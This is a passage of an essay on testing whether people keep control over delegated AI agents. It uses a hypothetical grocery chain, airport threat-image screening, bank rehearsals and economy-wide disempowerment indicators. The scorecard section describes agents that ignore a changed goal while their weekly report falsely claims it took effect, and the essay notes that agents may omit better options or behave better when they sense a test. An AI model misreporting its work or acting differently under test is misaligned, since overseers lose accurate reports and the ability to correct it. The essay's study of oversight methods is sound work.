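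Governments can cut payments that people have come to expect. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. The state supreme court upheld the cut in 2017 because the dividend needed the legislature's approval like any other spending. Residents could still vote out the politicians responsible, and the governor ended his campaign for re-election in 2018. A constitutional right to the dividend would protect it better, but only while courts can enforce the constitution.

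**Offices reserved for people**, such as judge, minister and company director, keep a person in a position to say no, but the law alone cannot make that person powerful. Every act of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708. Reserving too many offices could also do harm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares people who insist on deciding in a world of far more capable AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions.

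It makes sense to reserve for people the few offices that can change a goal, cancel a delegation or order the use of force. The people who hold them need staff and sources of information that do not depend on the machines. At the grocery chain, people would sit on the board and have a small team that can visit stores and read the raw data.

**Expiry dates on delegated powers** make someone decide again whether a machine should keep its authority. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since, so an expiry date can easily become a formality. It works better when renewal needs the consent of someone who doesn't benefit from the power, and when letting the power lapse is a realistic choice.

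The grocery chain could let the agents' authority expire every January unless the board renews it. Before the vote, the board could compare the agents' results with those of the ten stores where people still place the orders. If nobody at the chain could still place orders, the board would know it no longer had much choice but to renew.

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might combine income, health and leisure. Traders would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure.

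Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 100. One contract pays $1 per point in ten years if the government adopts a policy, and another pays at the same rate if it does not. If a contract's condition is not met, trades in it are cancelled. If the first contract sells for $62 and the second for $60, traders expect the policy to raise welfare by two points, and the government adopts it. AI systems could do most of the trading, and accurate ones would make money, while people would still decide how to define welfare.

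Prices can mislead, however. If a government usually cuts fuel tax only when it has private evidence of a coming boom, contracts that depend on a tax cut will sell for more even if the cut does nothing, because traders take it as a sign of the boom. Deciding a few cases at random would help separate the effect of a policy from the reasons for choosing it, though few voters would like having their fuel tax set this way.

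Hanson's plan also depends on the welfare measure, which is a proxy and could leave out things people care about, just as the grocery chain's margin leaves out the six customers who buy gluten-free bread. Voters would have to keep finding such omissions and changing the measure, while wealthy owners and their AI advisers lobbied to keep it the same.

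## Testing whether people are really in control

An organisation chart can show that the grocery chain's managers are allowed to change the agents' goals, refuse their orders and switch them off, but not what would happen if they tried. The managers can find out by trying each on a small scale, after writing down which results would count as failure. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of goals, so the managers should also specify whose control each test examines. For example, a store manager may be unable to change tomorrow's lettuce order even though head office can change every order in the chain.

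| Test | What to do | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | Give randomly chosen stores a new target | Time until orders change, and until the shelves do, compared with other stores | Reports mention the new target but the shelves stay the same |
| Plant errors | Mix invented bad orders with real ones, and block any that reviewers approve | Share of planted errors caught, and share of good orders refused | Reviewers approve planted errors, or catch them only by refusing nearly everything |
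| Order a stop | Without warning, tell the person on duty to halt one group of products | Minutes until the last order goes out | Orders continue, or the person on duty goes looking for permission |
| Run the work by hand | Switch off the agents in some stores for a day | Basic goods in stock over the next two days | Staff cannot finish in time, or shelves empty |
| Look for missing options | Ask a separate team for ideas before it sees the agents' proposals | How often managers prefer an idea that the agents left out | The agents often omit better options, or the team has no ideas |
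| Compare with always saying yes | Let a random sample of refused, low-risk orders go ahead | What the refusals save and what they cost | Results are no better than approving everything |

If the separate team has no ideas, either the agents' list was complete or the team no longer knows the business well enough. To tell which, the managers can remove a good option from some of the agents' lists and see whether the team suggests it.

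Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing a reviewer with someone who approves everything, because it treats all mistakes alike. If software passes on only suspicious orders, the chain's reviewer might see 48 a day, 8 of them bad. Someone who approved them all would be right 83% of the time. If the reviewer stops 6 of the bad orders and wrongly refuses 4 good ones, she is right 88% of the time. But if a bad order costs the chain $600 and a needless refusal costs $50, her refusals save a net $3,400 a day. Reviewing 48 orders at two minutes each costs about $50 in wages.

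### What airports have learned from planting threats

Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. At many European airports, a screener who catches too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before resuming work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

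Planting threats may improve performance as well as measure it, because people tend to miss things that almost never appear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters that rarely appeared. In one experiment, adding extra displays with planted letters raised the share of real targets that students found from about 69% to 74%, with no increase in false alarms. But when all the planted targets were the same letter, students became no better at finding the other target letter. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often.

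The participants were students looking at letters on a screen. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Scores on planted images are some guide to how well people detect real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the images also did better in these tests. But on average, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images, so a screener who scores 90% on planted images will not necessarily catch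 90% of real threats.

Planted threats may be easier to spot than real ones. The screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study judged that about a third of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene. Some described guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put one.

The grocery chain should therefore plant many kinds of mistake, copied from orders that really went wrong. If every planted error is an order for far too many pumpkins, reviewers will mostly get better at catching that kind of error.

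### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. With so few errors, luck could have moved her score up or down by several points. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible values for her true catch rate:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.78 ± 0.11, or roughly 67% to 89%.

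This seems to rule out a true rate of 90%, but only just. A reviewer whose true rate is 80% has a 44% chance of catching 41 or more out of 50, and a score of 41 would no longer rule out 90%. To compare two reviewers, or one reviewer before and after training, the number of planted errors needed for each score is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 80% and 90%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 errors for each score. Checking whether a reviewer with a true rate of 80% falls short of a fixed standard of 90% takes about 90 errors.

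At two planted errors a day, one reviewer would need 100 working days to see 200 of them, and her skill might change in that time. Five reviewers would together see 200 in 20 days. That is enough to judge the team, but each reviewer would have only 40 results, too few to discipline anyone fairly.

Airports have the same difficulty. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. When a low score has consequences for someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its reliability should become

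*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes almost four times as many images. In the study's first six months, it took 357 images instead of 93. By the last six months, most screeners were scoring so well that it was hard to tell them apart, and a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any of them had seen. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

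### Rehearsals in trading and banking

The EU's RTS 6 requires trading firms to examine their own algorithms every year. A firm's risk managers write a report on its trading systems, controls and continuity plans, internal auditors check it, and senior managers approve it. The firm must also show that its systems can handle twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If the grocery chain's busiest day had 14,000 orders, an equivalent test would use 28,000. But a self-assessment may miss as much as Knight Capital's compliance review did.

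Large US banks must file resolution plans, which explain how they could fail without causing a wider crisis. In 2016, regulators found the plans of five large banks not credible. In June 2024, they reported on whether Citigroup could close out its derivatives under conditions other than those in its own plan, and found material limitations. The grocery managers could similarly let someone outside the buying department choose the store, product and day of each test.

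Even a finished plan may go unused. Swiss authorities had one ready for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was collapsing in March 2023 they arranged for UBS to take it over instead.

Stock exchanges in the United States must test their backup systems with important members at least once a year. But few firms practise working without their computers, and most of what is known about doing so comes from emergencies. In March 2019 a cyberattack locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. Staff ran some production lines by hand, and retired workers came back to help at some sites.

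It is hard to tell whether such rehearsals improve performance, because serious failures are rare and regulators usually apply a rule to all similar firms at once, which leaves no untested group for comparison.

### The grocery chain's scorecard

Here is how the chain might do if it ran all six tests over two months, with head office as the principal.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
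| Make lettuce last five days instead of four, in 20 stores | Shelf life rises by 0.8 days within two weeks, relative to other stores | Up by 0.1 days after four weeks | Fail |
| Plant 50 errors | At least 80% caught, at most 10% of good orders refused | 80% caught, 10% of good orders refused | Unsettled, as the true catch rate could be 67% |
| Stop all frozen food orders | No orders after 30 minutes | Last order after 12 minutes | Pass |
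| Place orders by hand in 20 stores | 95% of basic goods in stock for two days | 97% | Pass |
| Look for missing options in 10 decisions | A better option in at most two | One | Pass, on little evidence |
| Compare with always saying yes | Refusals save more than they cost | About $3,350 a day saved after wages | Pass |

The managers should not average these results. Four passes do not make up for the failed test, because the managers were supposed to keep the ability to change the goal. They cannot reliably redirect the agents, so if their priorities change, they can only let the agents continue or switch them off.

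The agents that choose suppliers received the new target the same day and bought fresher lettuce. But the dates show that the agents that book trucks were still following the old instructions, so the lettuce lost the extra day in a warehouse. In their weekly report, the agents stated that the new standard was in effect. Only the person who bought lettuce from the stores and counted the days discovered that it was not.

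People should now approve changes to fresh-food deliveries until the chain fixes the fault, perhaps by making all the agents read their goals from one shared file. Managers should not give the agents new decisions in the meantime. After the repair, they should repeat the test with a different goal, such as fresher fish, because the repair may work only for lettuce. If the chain fails again, the board should renew only part of the agents' authority in January.

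Passing the manual test at a few stores also doesn't show that people could take over all of them. Seven people can place a day's orders for 20 stores by hand, but all 200 stores would need more than 60 people.

### What the tests can miss

People learn to recognise tests. In 2015 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Aviation Security* (2016), screeners did worse than when local staff had run the same tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Airports had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise, and one small airport relied on new hires, the National Guard and FBI staff.

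People can also come to recognize planted images. Catch rates rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from remembering the images. An AI agent might notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Chin and colleagues mention that Meta's safety policy already treats such awareness as a warning sign.

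An organisation can also run good tests and ignore the results. In 2013 nearly 14% of US airports sent TSA no data from planted images, and GAO found that TSA did not track whether airports followed the recommendations from its covert tests. TSA later began tracking this, but in 2019 GAO concluded that TSA still needed to address the vulnerabilities its tests revealed.

Rare disasters mostly go untested. Stopping frozen food orders on a quiet day in February is little evidence that the chain could stop everything two days before Christmas while a storm closes the main warehouse. Years without such a disaster are little evidence either. If it has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chain has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, whether or not it could cope.

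### Measuring a whole economy

Nobody has a comparable test for a whole economy, because no government could switch off every firm's agents for a day or give a random half of the country a different goal. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators instead. They would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. In politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in making policy and the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. In culture, they would measure how much of what is widely read and watched is still made by people. They also want to track how power in one area is used to gain power in another, for example through AI's role in lobbying.

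Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well an economy or a state serves people. It is also unclear how to tell AI that helps people decide from AI that replaces them. The grocery chain's agents place 10,000 orders a day whether or not they respond to a new lettuce target, so counting the decisions AI makes would not reveal the most important failure, which is agents not responding to the target.

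Researchers could come closer to a changed-goal test by measuring how quickly automated firms respond when the law changes. For example, when California's rule on automated dismissals takes effect in July 2027, they could compare how soon dismissals change at firms that use software to recommend them and at firms where managers still decide. They could make this comparison in both California and neighbouring states. But a firm that easily follows one new rule about dismissals may still be very hard to redirect when a rule threatens its main source of profit.
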